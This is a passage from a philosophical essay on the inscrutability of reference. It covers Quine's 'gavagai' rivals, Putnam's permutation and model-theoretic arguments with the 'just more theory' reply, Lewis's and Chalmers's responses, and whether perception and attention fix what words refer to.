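Without this reply, the part reading has the strange result that someone tugging the white ear of a black rabbit could truly say, "This is a white ear, but it is also a mostly black rabbit." People would take that sentence for a pun. Williams calls Fodor's example a serious problem, and it seems to me the best reason in this literature for rejecting the reading on which "gavagai" applies to any rabbit part.

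Rabbit stages are harder to rule out. Evans argued that a language about stages could not handle the past tense, since "A rabbit was running" can be true even if the running stage was the animal's last. Wright and Mark Richard answered that the sentence can mean that at some past time there was a rabbit stage and it was running, which does not require any rabbit to exist now. Fodor's test does not count against the stage reading either, because its counterpart is "There is something that is both a statue and a lump of clay", which people readily accept. Williams finds the case for stages strong, though he tests it only on a fragment of English and has no proof that it works for the whole language.

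### How children take new words

Developmental psychology provides evidence from children who have hardly begun to learn the words and grammar for identifying and counting things. Quine thought that a child's first words do not pick out individual objects, and that the child comes to talk about objects only by learning words such as "same" and "another". In 1991 the psychologists Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke tested this with two-year-olds. They showed a child an unfamiliar solid object, gave it a made-up name, and then offered a choice between a whole object of the same shape in a different material and some pieces of the original material. The children tended to apply the name to the whole object. When the experimenters instead named a soft substance, such as a gel, arranged in a distinctive shape, the children tended to choose the same substance in a new arrangement. Children's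 mastery of the grammar that separates nouns like "dog" from nouns like "water" did not explain the difference.

The result counts against Quine's account of learning, but it does little to settle his puzzle about objects and their undetached parts. The experiment tested whether children distinguish objects from stuff, and the pieces they could choose were separate from any whole object. A child who thought the new word meant "undetached part of a thing of this shape" would also pass over the loose pieces and choose the whole object, because that is where the undetached parts are.

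Infants' expectations about number bear on the puzzle more directly. In a 1992 experiment, Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll on a small stage, hid it behind a screen, and then let them see a hand place a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two, which suggests that they expected two. They seem to have tracked whole dolls rather than arms, legs and heads, so children probably come to language already prepared to count whole bodies. But these infants had not yet used a word, and the fact that they track two things does not settle exactly how much of each doll belongs to the thing they track.

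### A one-to-one mapping passes every test

Calvo Garzon uses this gap to propose a part reading that is much harder to refute. He takes "gavagai" to refer to undetached parts that make up 99 per cent of a rabbit, including 99 per cent of its surface. The white foot is no longer a problem, because it is far too small to be such a part. A rabbit with 99 per cent of its surface white is a white rabbit by ordinary standards. Fodor's example does not rule out this reading either, since no ear is 99 per cent of a rabbit.

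Each rabbit has many 99 per cent parts, depending on which one per cent is left out, but any two of these within the same rabbit overlap. If the speaker counts only parts that do not overlap, two rabbits still give a count of two. Calvo Garzon adds that even watching someone check the count would not show whether they were counting rabbits or parts. A speaker crawling through an overgrown orchard to find out whether exactly two rabbits live there would look in the same places and stop at the same moment if they were counting these parts instead.

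The proposal still gets some sentences wrong. A 99 per cent part of a two-kilo rabbit weighs 1.98 kilos, and a part that leaves out a small black spot may be white all over when the rabbit is not. The translator can fix this by choosing one large part for each rabbit and reinterpreting every other word to match. This turns the proposal into a proxy function, like the one that maps each rabbit to the rabbit minus its tail. "Weighs two kilos" is then true of the tailless part just when the whole rabbit weighs two kilos, and "has a tail" is true of it just when the whole rabbit has one.

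No structural test can rule out this reading, on which "gavagai" refers to a rabbit's tailless part and other words are reinterpreted to match. The function that maps each thing to its counterpart is one-to-one, so every count stays the same. A brown rabbit with a white foot is still not a white gavagai, because the new "white" is true of the rabbit's tailless part only if the old "white" was true of the rabbit. Nothing is both a rabbit and an ear on the new reading, because nothing was on the old one. The new reading also has as many rules as the old, combined in the same way, so the pattern of what a speaker learns or loses can't distinguish them. Showing that "gavagai" refers to the whole animal requires a fact about the speaker beyond which sentences the speaker accepts and how those sentences are built.

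## Permutation arguments and Putnam's "just more theory" reply

No test based on the sentences speakers accept can rule out the mapping that sends each rabbit to its tailless part. Hilary Putnam used mappings of this kind to argue more broadly that anyone who proposes a further fact to rule them out, such as a causal link or a conscious experience, only adds sentences to a theory, and that the same mappings then reinterpret those sentences too.

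Putnam's mappings are permutations. A permutation is a one-to-one mapping of a domain of objects onto itself, so it is a proxy function whose proxies are the original objects in a new order.

### A permutation of three objects

Suppose a domain contains only a rabbit, a fox and an oak. A language for describing them has one name, "Ruby", for the rabbit, one predicate, "is an animal", and one relation word, "chases". The fox is chasing the rabbit, and nothing else is chasing anything. The extension of a predicate is the set of things it is true of, and the extension of a relation word is the set of ordered pairs it is true of.

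Now send the rabbit to the fox, the fox to the oak and the oak to the rabbit, and let every word follow.

| Expression | Original referent or extension | After the permutation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ruby" | the rabbit | the fox |
| "is an animal" | the rabbit and the fox | the fox and the oak |
| "chases" | the pair (fox, rabbit) | the pair (oak, fox) |

Atomic sentences, which have no quantifiers or connectives, keep their truth values. "Ruby is an animal" was true because the rabbit was in the extension of "is an animal", and it is still true because the fox is in the new extension. "Ruby chases Ruby" was false because the pair (rabbit, rabbit) was not in the extension of "chases", and it is still false because the pair (fox, fox) is not in the new one.

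The quantified sentence "Everything that chases something is an animal" was true because the only chaser, the fox, was an animal. It is still true under the new interpretation because the only chaser is now the oak, which is in the new extension of "is an animal". "Everything is an animal" was false because the oak was outside the original extension of "is an animal", and it is still false because the rabbit is outside the new one.

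"Whatever something chases is identical to Ruby" is true on both readings, because the only thing chased is the rabbit on the original reading and the fox on the new one, and "Ruby" refers to that animal each time. "Identical" keeps its usual meaning, as it does under any proxy function. Sher points out in *The model-theoretic argument* that the rest of the logical vocabulary also keeps its meaning, but that "causes" can be reinterpreted just as "cat" can.

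Three objects have six permutations, one of which leaves everything in place, so even this tiny language has five rivals to its intended interpretation. The truth values of its sentences do not favour any of the six. Concluding that nothing else does either requires the further assumption that a theory of what words refer to only has to fit data about whole sentences. *The Price of Inscrutability* calls this assumption a sentential constraint. In the simplest version, the data are the sentences that ordinary speakers assent to.

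### Cats and cherries

A reinterpretation also has to fit other possible situations, such as one in which the fox gives up the chase. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam met this requirement by letting the new referents vary with the circumstances. In his example, "A cat is on a mat," he kept the usual meaning of "on" and reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" differently in three kinds of situation.

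| Situation | "Cat" applies to | "Mat" applies to | The sentence, on both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat, and some cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
| Some cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

In the last situation, the new reading makes the sentence false because no cherry is on a quark, a particle far smaller than an atom. The actual world is an example of the first situation, so "cat" refers to cherries here on the new reading. Yet the sentence has the same truth value on both readings in every possible world.

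These definitions cover only one sentence. For the rest of the language, Putnam gave a general proof that permutes the objects in each possible world separately and adjusts every word's extension in that world to match. The result matters because many philosophers identify a sentence's content with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Even someone who knew that set for every English sentence could not work out from it whether "cat" refers to cats or cherries.

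The new "cat" looks contrived, because whether it applies to a thing depends on what is happening to cats and cherries elsewhere. Putnam replied that speakers who started with the new words would have to define our "cat" by cases, and it would look just as contrived to them.

### What the other model-theoretic arguments assume

Putnam also used theorems from model theory, the branch of logic that studies how the truth of sentences depends on their interpretation. A model of a theory is a domain plus an assignment of referents that makes all the theory's sentences true.

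In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) begins with an ideal theory, one that passes every test of observation, consistency and simplicity that people could apply. He assumes that the world has infinitely many pieces and that the theory includes this claim. Since the theory is consistent, the completeness theorem, in the form he uses, guarantees that it has a model of every infinite size. He picks a model the same size as the world, pairs its objects one-to-one with the world's pieces, and takes each word to refer to the pieces paired with its referents in the model. The theory is then true of the world. He concludes that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory might still be false.

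This argument does not need an initial interpretation on which the theory is true of the world, whereas a permutation argument starts with an interpretation and rearranges its referents. This argument therefore has the more dramatic conclusion that truth is too easy to achieve. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, notes that the argument works for any consistent theory, ideal or not, and hardly needs a major theorem. A consistent theory has a model by definition, and any domain with enough objects can contain a copy of that model. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman anticipated the argument in 1928.

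Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, relies instead on the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. A set is countable if it has no more members than there are whole numbers. According to the theorem, a theory stated in ordinary first-order logic, which generalises only over the objects in the domain, has a countable model if it has any model. In the theorem's stronger form, we can obtain a countable model by leaving objects out of any larger one. This applies even to set theory, which implies that the real numbers are uncountable. The smaller model contains only countably many objects, but it lacks the pairing that would match its "real numbers" with the whole numbers, so "The real numbers are uncountable" is still true in it. Putnam infers that neither axioms nor measurements settle what "set" refers to.

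The argument requires an uncountable domain, since otherwise nothing would need to be left out. It also does little to make "rabbit" indeterminate. The smaller model keeps the old extensions except for the omitted objects, and it can keep the whole extension of any predicate that applies to only countably many things, so "rabbit" could still refer to every rabbit. The permutation argument is the one that bears on Quine's puzzle. It also assumes the least about the domain, which need only contain two objects whose swap would change what some word applies to.

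Sher objects to using models for this purpose. The logician Alfred Tarski designed them to test whether one sentence follows logically from another. Because that test has to ignore what words like "cat" refer to, models unsurprisingly cannot identify what those words refer to. This is a good reason not to expect a formal theory to fix its own referents, but Sher acknowledges that the permutation argument does not need models and answers it separately.

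### What Putnam lets experience do

Putnam took experience into account by requiring an acceptable interpretation to meet operational constraints, which connect sentences with observation. Lampronti (2024), in *Why the Causal Theory of Reference Fails to Immunize Metaphysical Realism*, explains that these constraints admit only interpretations that make certain sentences true when certain experiential conditions hold. For example, if it looks in every way as if there is a cow ahead, an acceptable interpretation must make "There is a cow in front of me" true.

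A permuted interpretation meets this requirement automatically, because it makes the same sentences true as the original. The sentence about the cow is still true, though "cow" may now apply to pine trees. So experience fixes the truth value of the whole sentence but not what each word in it refers to.

Putnam allowed observation to supply the value of every measurable magnitude at every point of space and time whose coordinates are fractions. One might object that instruments could have registered far more than they did, since moving a detector by any distance at all would have changed its readings. Putnam replied that people could know the distance only to within some margin, so the number of facts stays countable and a countable model can fit them all.

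Those who say that thinking of a rabbit feels different from thinking of a rabbit part want experience to settle what a particular concept is about. Putnam's operational constraints use experience only to decide which sentences are true, so he needed a separate argument against their view, and the "just more theory" reply can supply one.

### The reply, first against causation and then against experience

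Suppose a realist says that "Ruby" refers to the rabbit because the rabbit, not the fox, caused people to use the name. We can illustrate Putnam's reply by adding a fourth object to the three, a particular utterance of "Ruby", which the permutation leaves in place. We also add the words "caused", which is true of the pair (rabbit, utterance), and "refers to", which is true of the pair (utterance, rabbit).

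1. The realist has offered a piece of theory, that Ruby caused the utterance and that the utterance refers to whatever caused it.
2. If this is correct, it belongs in our total theory, along with everything else we accept.
3. The permutation reinterprets the new words together with the old ones. "Ruby" names the fox, "caused" is true of the pair (fox, utterance), and "refers to" is true of the pair (utterance, fox).
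4. Both of the realist's sentences are therefore true on the new interpretation.
5. So adding them to the theory has not ruled that interpretation out.

The realist will want to say that "caused" means causation, not some relation between the fox and the utterance. But Putnam finds it just as puzzling how "causes" can refer to one particular relation as how "cat" can refer to cats. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, his argument turns causality, which had seemed to anchor language in reality, into just another relation open to interpretation.

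More theory often does help fix a referent. In Lewis's example, a detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The description picks someone out because its words already have referents. Putnam's argument applies to the whole vocabulary at once, so there are no words with settled referents to rely on, except perhaps the logical ones. Lewis uses "global descriptivism" for the view that all our words get their referents together, from the theory they jointly express, and he agrees that Putnam has refuted it.

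Suppose the realist appeals to experience instead. The domain now includes the experience someone has when thinking of Ruby, and the theory includes the sentence "This experience fixes Ruby as the referent of that utterance." Originally "fixes" relates the experience, the rabbit and the utterance. After the permutation it relates the experience, the fox and the utterance, and the sentence is still true. A more thorough permutation could move the experience as well, so that the word "experience" applied to oaks. If the realist adds that the experience is vivid, or that nobody could mistake it for another, those sentences will also stay true under permutation.

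Putnam made a similar point about sense data, the immediate objects of experience. Some philosophers had hoped to treat them as hard facts and to explain the rest of language in terms of them. He replied that if words for sense data are supposed to refer as the realist describes, the same argument applies to them, with the speaker's past and future sense data replacing external objects.

Putnam's reply rests on a view of concepts that he traces to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. If a concept is an item in the mind, it is a kind of sign, and adding a second sign, such as "refers" or "causes", does not attach the first to anything. If a concept is a way of using signs, it may explain what understanding is, but Putnam denies that it singles out one relation between words and things. The only other option he saw was a direct grasp, which he considered mysterious. On Putnam's view,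 a feeling that merely accompanied the word "rabbit" would be another sign.

### Stating a constraint and its holding

Lewis answers that the reply confuses two requirements. The first is that an interpretation should make the sentence "Ruby caused the utterance" true, which the permuted interpretation does. The second is that an interpretation should assign to "Ruby" the thing that caused the utterance. The permuted interpretation violates this requirement because it assigns the fox, which did not cause the utterance. A causal theorist imposes the second requirement, which would exclude the permuted interpretation even if nobody had ever stated the requirement.

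Chalmers makes the same distinction in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, based on why a constraint fixes reference. A theory-internal constraint fixes reference because speakers accept it or tend to judge in accordance with it, while a theory-external constraint fixes reference whether or not they do. Putnam is right that anyone can write down a constraint and add it to a theory. But this does not make the constraint theory-internal, just as stating the theory that a virus spreads by contact does not make its spread depend on anyone accepting the theory.

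In the three-object example, suppose that something outside the theory requires "chases" to be true of the pair (fox, rabbit) and of nothing else. Any permutation that respects this must map the fox and the rabbit to themselves, and therefore the oak too. This rules out all five rival interpretations. If the constraint applied only to "is an animal", a permutation could still swap the fox and the rabbit, because the predicate would still be true of the same two things. Fixing one word from outside the theory can therefore fix all the others, but only if that word distinguishes between the objects.

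Lewis himself proposes that words tend to refer to natural things and kinds, meaning those with real boundaries in nature. But he concedes in a note that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem hardly less eligible as referents than rabbits.

This answer to Putnam does not favour experience over causation. Putnam thought that philosophers who believe in a direct grasp of things escape his argument, and that their only fault is being unscientific. Lewis sees no reason to exempt them. He asks why grasping a cat with some supernatural sense should fix reference better than holding her in one's hands. If the "just more theory" reply defeats causal accounts of reference, it also defeats accounts based on direct grasp or experience. If experience can fix reference without anyone stating that it does, so can causation. Advocates of experience therefore need a further reason to think that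 it settles whether a word refers to rabbits or to their parts when causation does not.

### How much of the reply survives

Lewis admits that his distinction will not defeat a determined opponent in debate. The opponent asks how determinate reference is possible, the realist names a constraint, and the opponent asks how the words in that answer refer. The realist can repeat the answer, which begs the question, or give a different one and face the same challenge. Lewis, following Michael Devitt, says that the realist's answer may still be true, and its words may refer determinately because of the constraint they describe. This seems right, because the opponent's ability to question every statement of a constraint does not show that no constraint holds.

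Sher proposes that a theory of reference can borrow the word "cause" from other theories in which it already has a meaning, and that we can later revise those theories using what we learn about reference. Sher accepts that this never produces reference from nothing. The proposal is a sensible description of how people inquire into reference, but Putnam's question was about all our words at once, including the words in those other theories.

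A better case for Putnam is that even if a constraint holds, something has to explain why that constraint matters and not another. The permuted interpretation violates causation, but it conforms to a different relation, causation*, which the fox bears to the utterance. If any set of pairs is a relation, causation* exists as surely as causation does. Lewis needs it to be a fact that conforming to causation, and not to causation*, makes something the referent of a name. If he says that this is simply what reference is, Putnam's defender can ask whether "reference" refers to reference or to its permuted counterpart.

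Shamik Dasgupta's "Realism and the Absence of Value" (2018) makes a demand of this form about a different subject. Many metaphysicians believe that some ways of classifying things match the world's own structure and that it is better to think in those terms. Dasgupta asks why it is better and finds none of the answers he considers satisfactory. A defender of Putnam can likewise ask why causation or experience should be the relation that counts for reference. Unless one can answer, calling it the relation that counts only gives it a label.

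One answer is that causation has a special status in fixing reference because we decided it should. Putnam thought that "we interpret our languages or nothing does", and Lewis agrees that if Putnam were right, the "just more theory" reply would succeed, since a decision about how words refer is one more thing we say or think. Lewis therefore denies that speakers' intentions settle how reference works. But then the special status of causation must either be a basic fact or have an explanation that does not depend on speakers' decisions.

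The demand may prove too much. One could also ask why the motion of molecules, rather than some permuted counterpart, counts as heat, and few people would conclude that there is no fact about what heat is. Putnam's defender will answer that we can explain heat because our words already refer, but we cannot assume that they refer when explaining reference itself. Putnam's request for an explanation is therefore fair, but it does not prove that reference is indeterminate.

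The reply is more damaging to causal theories as some of their supporters hold them. Chalmers observes that the evidence for a causal constraint comes from speakers' own judgements, such as the judgement that "Gödel" refers to the person responsible for our use of the name. If causation matters because speakers judge this way, it is part of the speakers' theory. Lewis prefers a view on which causation enters through the descriptions that speakers associate with words. He accepts that this is just more theory, so he looks for his constraint elsewhere.

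Appeals to experience can face the same problem. In a chapter that uses experience against Putnam, *A Defense of Russellian Descriptivism* (van der Gaast 2014) suggests that part of the meaning of "green" is that it refers to the property that makes things look a certain way. If this is only something speakers believe about green things, Putnam can reinterpret "look". But van der Gaast's main example does not depend on what anyone believes. Suppose "grue" applies to green things before 2050 and to blue things afterwards, and someone is watching an emerald as 2050 begins. Van der Gaast argues that if "green" meant "grue", the watcher would notice a change and say that the gem had changed colour. In fact, the watcher would notice nothing, because the emerald would look just as it did before.

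The watcher's experience stays the same, and this is a fact about the watcher rather than a sentence in a theory, so it can constrain reference from outside the theory. But the example does not show that experience is needed, because a camera that responds to colour would also register no change at midnight. Van der Gaast also holds that thoughts are about things in the surroundings only to the extent that this makes a difference to experience and action. If it makes no such difference whether "rabbit" refers to whole rabbits or to tailless ones, this account cannot settle which of them it refers to.

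Chalmers gives experience a more limited role. He thinks acquaintance, a direct awareness of things such as the quality of redness, fixes the referents of a few basic concepts, including those of colour, space, "I" and "now", and he suspects that acquaintance depends on consciousness. On his view, other concepts get their content mainly from their role in a thinker's inferences, so a thinker could refer to rabbits without having a special rabbit feeling. As with "chases" in the three-object example, a few fixed concepts could fix the rest, if they distinguish a whole rabbit from one without its tail. Chalmers leaves open what acquaintance consists in. He admits that if it is a basic relation, his view comes close to treating reference as basic, at least for those few concepts.

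### What an appeal to experience has to be

Someone who appeals to experience can escape Putnam's reply only by claiming that having the experience rules out the rival referents, whether or not the thinker believes it does. On this view, a person who had never heard of phenomenal character, or who denied that thoughts have any, would still refer to rabbits. The experience must also help determine what a single word or concept is about, because permutations preserve the truth value of every sentence that observation could support.

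The experience also cannot be one of Kripke's raw feels, because something else would then have to connect the feeling with rabbits, and Putnam could ask what that was. What it is like to have the experience must by itself make it an experience of a whole rabbit rather than of all of the rabbit except its tail. Seeing a rabbit is the most obvious candidate.

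## Whether seeing an object fixes reference to it

When someone looks at a rabbit, points to it and says "That is brown", the word "that" is a perceptual demonstrative, a word for something the speaker currently perceives. The speaker does not have to state a theory of what "that" refers to. If seeing the rabbit ties the word to it, experience constrains reference from outside the speaker's theory, as a reply to Putnam requires.

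### Campbell on conscious attention

John Campbell developed this proposal in his book *Reference and Consciousness* (2002). He holds that people know what "that" refers to by consciously attending to the object. They must pick it out from its surroundings, as figure from ground, rather than just have it somewhere in the visual field. According to Brinck's review of the book, attention selects a location, and the visual system then binds the features it registers there, such as a colour and a shape, into one thing. Conscious attention to that thing lets the person check claims about it and act on it. Campbell therefore uses knowledge of the referent to explain how people use the word, whereas Quine started from the use.

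In *Atención, referencia e inescrutabilidad*, Ávila Cañamares (2014) reconstructs Campbell's case against Quine. Campbell first argues that stimulation alone does not explain when speakers assent to a sentence. In inattentional blindness, an object affects a person's eyes in the normal way, but the person does not notice it because they are attending to something else. Such a person would not assent to "Rabbit?" even with a rabbit in plain view. Campbell then argues that attention differs according to its object. Someone attending to a rabbit stage will stop attending when the stage ends, while someone attending to the rabbit will continue. Someone attending to a single part will notice blood there but miss it elsewhere on the animal.

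Ávila Cañamares thinks Quine could accept most of this. In later work, Quine wrote that pointing helps learners by making part of a scene stand out. He also granted that people and other higher animals innately perceive bodies, but he reserved "full" reference for speakers who can ask whether this is the same ball as before or another just like it. Two people might watch a rabbit in the same way and for the same time while one thinks of it as a lasting animal and the other as a series of stages, so attention does not settle what a person believes there is. Campbell could reply that attention may still settle what "that" refers to, since people can refer to a thing while holding odd beliefs about it.

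### Putnam's change of mind about perception

Putnam came to think that his model-theoretic argument depended on a mistaken picture of perception. In *Argument teoriomodelowy a poszukiwanie realizmu zdroworozsądkowego*, Putnam (2011) recalls that the physicist Cesar Gomez suggested this to him at a conference in Madrid, and that he disagreed at first but changed his mind after some years. He defended what he called natural or common-sense realism in his 1994 Dewey Lectures, and Szubka (2024), in *Putnam's Natural Realism and Its Problems*, notes that he kept amending it.

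Reynolds (2003), in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference*, defends the new version of the argument, which Putnam directed against indirect realism. This is the view that people perceive outer objects only by being aware of inner representations of them. On Putnam's account of its assumptions, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If indirect realism is true, the mind's operations begin with inner representations, and outer things affect these only as causes.
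2. Observation can then constrain interpretations only through how things seem, and permuted interpretations meet that constraint.
3. A cow is only one of many things in the causal history of seeming to see a cow, and the mind has no way to single it out.
4. So, if indirect realism is true, nothing settles that "cow" refers to cows.

Putnam continued to defend the reasoning, including the "just more theory" step, but he rejected indirect realism. He thought that if people see cows themselves, there is no puzzle about how the mind connects the word "cow" with the animal, at least where people can observe the referent. Seeing a cow is already a way of knowing about it, not merely an effect it has on the mind.

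Reynolds argues that this version makes better sense of Putnam's earlier replies to causal theorists and can also give causal theorists a reason to adopt direct realism. If they perceived only inner items, Putnam's puzzle about the word "cause" would return.

Direct realism is a good answer to an interpretation on which "cow" refers to pine trees on another continent. It helps less with Quine's candidates, because someone who sees a rabbit presumably also sees its ear and its present stage. Seeing them directly does not decide which of them "that" refers to.

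### What attention and grouping add

In *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, White tries to identify what in experience fixes its content. Earlier defenders of phenomenal intentionality had said little about this. Galen Strawson, for example, asserted that the quality of an experience can fix its content but did not explain how.

White begins with attention. In a 2004 experiment by Marisa Carrasco and colleagues, people looked at a point midway between two striped patches after a brief cue drew their attention to the left, the right or the centre. They reported the tilt of whichever patch looked higher in contrast, and tended to choose the one they were attending to. The experimenters concluded that attention changes how things look. Jacob Beck and Keith Schneider think the question caused the result, because people who have to choose between two equal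 patches pick the one that stands out. When people judged only whether the patches looked equal, attention made no difference. But Beck and Schneider agree that attention makes an object more prominent in experience. White can accept either interpretation. Attention either changes the properties an experience attributes to an object or selects the object to which it attributes them.

The visual system also has to separate an object from its surroundings before anyone can attend to it. If a hand is clasping a glass, for example, parts of the glass may be as close to the hand as to each other. Gestalt principles describe how the visual system separates objects. Elements tend to look like parts of one thing if they are close together, look alike, lie along a smooth line, have a closed outline around them or move together. White cites experiments reviewed by William Prinzmetal in which people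 wrongly combined features of different items more often when the items belonged to the same perceptual group, as we would expect if grouping marks out the objects available to attention.

White's main example is the Kanizsa triangle, a figure made of three black discs on a white page, each with a wedge missing. The missing wedges mark the corners of a triangle, and their edges line up with no lines joining them. Most people see a white triangle lying on top of three complete discs, because the visual system treats the aligned edges as continuous. The triangle looks brighter than the rest of the page, although both reflect the same amount of light. White argues that the perception must represent a triangle covering three discs rather than three notched discs on a plain page, because the extra brightness is an illusion, and an illusion requires a mismatch between what a perception represents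 and what is there. White finds it difficult to see what could give the perception this content other than the way the figure looks.

The example is a good reason to think that perceptual content depends on how the visual system organises a scene. But the two contents it distinguishes involve different surfaces, since only one includes a triangle. A rabbit and the sum of its undetached parts have the same surfaces, so we need a further argument to show that grouping can distinguish them.

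Another difficulty is that unconscious processing might fix reference by itself, while experience merely accompanies it. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, they are reliably right. White replies that such unconscious states determinately represent a line, and not a stage of a line, only because they normally help to produce a conscious experience of one. This assumes that experience can determine what a state represents when causes and biological functions cannot, which is what the objector doubts. White also says that without experience, we would have little reason to think that grouping affects content at all, but that concerns how we discover the content rather than what determines it.

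Others give experience a smaller role. Barkasi, in *The role of experience in demonstrative thought*, argues that experience makes visual information available for directing attention voluntarily, but that something else could do this instead. *Reference, perception, and attention* argues that processing in the dorsal stream, a visual pathway in the brain, can determine reference without the conscious attention that Campbell requires.

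### Four rivals to the rabbit

Suppose someone watches a brown rabbit hop across grass and says "that". Which of four rival referents does the experience exclude?

The cosmic complement, everything physical except the rabbit, is the easiest to exclude. The rabbit looks like a figure with its own shape, and the grass looks like a background that continues behind it. The complement includes the grass, but also the far side of the moon and the observer's head, and nobody sees all these as one thing. The experience of figure and ground therefore excludes the complement. But we can also exclude it without appealing to experience, by using a causal theory or Nimtz's principle that a word's referent lies in the region that prompts its use.

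An ear is a harder case because it has its own outline and people can attend to it separately. But someone watching the whole animal hop sees the ear and the body move together within a single outline, with no boundary at the base of the ear. This excludes the ear, and also the rabbit without its tail if the tail is in view. It does not exclude the rabbit without its liver. Nobody watching can see the liver, so the animal minus its liver has the same visible outline, colour and motion as the whole animal, and would look just as solid.

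Grouping does even less to exclude the sum of the rabbit's undetached parts, the single object those parts make up. White contrasts seeing a unified, bounded whole with seeing an assemblage of distinct parts. This contrast is a reason to deny that "that" refers to many things at once. But the sum is one thing, with the same outline and fur as the rabbit, and it follows the same path across the grass. Some philosophers would say that the sum and the rabbit are the same thing, in which case there is no rival to exclude. Those who distinguish them point out that the rabbit could survive losing an ear, but the sum of all its present parts could not. We can't tell by watching an intact rabbit whether the thing we see could survive that loss.

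The way the rabbit seems to persist as it moves counts against the momentary stage as the referent. White argues that because a rabbit's parts move together, we group our successive perceptions as perceptions of one lasting thing. The watcher seems to see something cross the grass, and a momentary stage does not last long enough to do that. A defender of stages could say that a stage counts as having been elsewhere if an earlier stage of the same animal was there, but the experience seems to be of one thing that was in both places. This experience does not exclude a longer stage, such as the part of the rabbit's life from when the watcher starts looking to when the watcher stops, because that stage is present throughout the hop. Campbell's test does not exclude it either, because the watcher's attention ends when this stage does.

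### Whether "presents" can also be permuted

A follower of Putnam can object that a permutation reinterprets "presents" along with every other word, as it did "caused" and "fixes". White considers a related Quinean objection, that people's reports of how things look, and the psychological terms we use to explain those reports, also have rival interpretations. He replies that Quine reaches this conclusion only by ignoring first-person evidence. The more direct reply follows the one Lewis gave about causation. The proposal is that presenting an object fixes reference, not that a sentence about presenting does.

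Campbell's account of experience explains what this relation could be. On his relational view, seeing a rabbit is a relation between a person and the rabbit, and the rabbit is a constituent of the experience. If we replaced it with an exactly similar rabbit, the experience would be different, even if the person could not tell. There is no inner picture that has to be connected to the rabbit by a further relation. Campbell suggested to Ávila Cañamares that this could also answer Quine, because attending to a rabbit and attending to a rabbit stage would be different states with different constituents.

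On Campbell's relational view, the object seen is a constituent of the experience. This would give the word "that" a determinate referent, but it does not explain why the constituent is the rabbit and not a stage of the rabbit or the sum of its parts, which are in the same place and reflect the same light. The view also makes less depend on how things seem to the subject, since two experiences that the subject cannot tell apart may have different objects. Such experiences differ in their relation to the surroundings, which brings the view closer to the causal theories that experience was supposed to improve on. Brinck also objects that Campbell uses "object" ambiguously. Early in visual processing, attention works on clusters of features at locations, and these do not correspond one-to-one to the three-dimensional things that people experience.

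On Loar's non-relational account, directedness belongs to the experience itself, so someone hallucinating can think "that horrifying animal" even though no animal is there. Permuting outer objects therefore doesn't change the directedness. But a defender of Loar still needs Lewis's reply to explain why one outer relation, rather than its permuted counterpart, determines the referent. If the directedness were towards a single, bounded, lasting body, it would exclude the ear and the momentary stage, but not the sum.

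Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, objects to Loar's example of the isolated brain. Wilson argues that philosophers who hold that visual experience requires an active body in an environment will find such a brain no easier to conceive than a box of air that has visual experiences.

### Seeing something without seeing it as a rabbit

Philosophers disagree about whether perception represents kinds such as rabbits or only features such as colour, shape, size and location. If it represents only features, an experience might present a brown, furry shape without presenting anything as a rabbit. White points out that Quine's puzzle arises in either case, since we can also ask whether someone sees a circle, a stage of a circle or several arcs. Even if experience settled what the person sees, it would not follow that they were thinking about rabbits.

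Defenders of a relational view can answer that seeing an object does not require seeing it as anything in particular. A baby can look at a rabbit without having any idea what a rabbit is. Bertrand Russell held that acquaintance, or direct awareness, does not depend on concepts. Nes explains in *Acquaintance, Conceptual Capacities, and Attention* that Campbell is sympathetic to this idea, while Wilfrid Sellars and John McDowell object that perception can be a source of knowledge only if conceptual capacities are already involved. If Russell was right, "that" could refer to a rabbit before the speaker had learned the word "rabbit".

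But a speaker with no relevant concept may have nothing that determines where the object ends or what would count as the same object later. A sortal concept, such as *rabbit* or *ear*, determines both. "That rabbit" would exclude the stage and the sum if "rabbit" already referred to rabbits, but the appeal to experience was meant to explain how "rabbit" comes to refer to them.

A non-relational account could respond that experience itself represents bodies in general. Loar says that he cannot conceive of visual experience as pure sensation, because vision is already focused on objects and the spaces around them. Wynn's experiments with dolls also suggest that infants keep track of bodies before they learn words for them. A general notion of a body would not require the speaker to have the concept of a rabbit. But the sum of the rabbit's parts and the rabbit without its liver are also bodies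 in this sense, so the notion does not distinguish the rabbit from them.

### From seen things to unseen ones

Putnam limited his claim about perception to things people can observe, but people also talk about electrons, extinct animals and rabbits that nobody has seen. Ávila Cañamares points out that ordinary talk about objects goes far beyond what speakers can pick out with "this" and "that". Even if attention fixed what "this" and "that" refer to, we would still need an account of how those two words fix what other words refer to, and Ávila Cañamares does not know whether there is one.

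Suppose that seeing an object fixes reference to it, so that every acceptable permutation leaves in place everything that anyone has ever seen. A permutation could still swap an unseen rabbit with an unseen stone. "Rabbit" would then apply to all the rabbits that people have seen, and also to the stone. Defining a rabbit as anything of the same kind as *that* would rule this out only if "the same kind" already referred to the right relation, and seeing that several animals are alike does not settle which unseen things are like them.

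White suggests that perception could give determinate content to other thoughts through the conditions for having a concept. The idea comes from Christopher Peacocke, who held that people have certain concepts only if they are disposed to use them in certain perceptual states. For example, someone who was never inclined to judge that a thing is red when it looked red would not have the concept *red*. If experience determines the content of those perceptual states, it also helps determine the content of thoughts about red things that are out of sight. White leaves this theory for later work.

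A description might also fix reference, as in Lewis's example of Jack the Ripper. "The animal behind that hedge" can pick out an unseen rabbit if "animal", "behind" and "that hedge" already refer. Perception may help with "behind", since people often see one thing behind another, and similar descriptions could extend reference to things too small to see. But a description cannot be more determinate than the words in it. If seeing a rabbit leaves open whether "that" refers to the animal or to the sum of its parts, "another one like that" leaves the same question open about every unseen rabbit.

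## What the experience of understanding shows about thought

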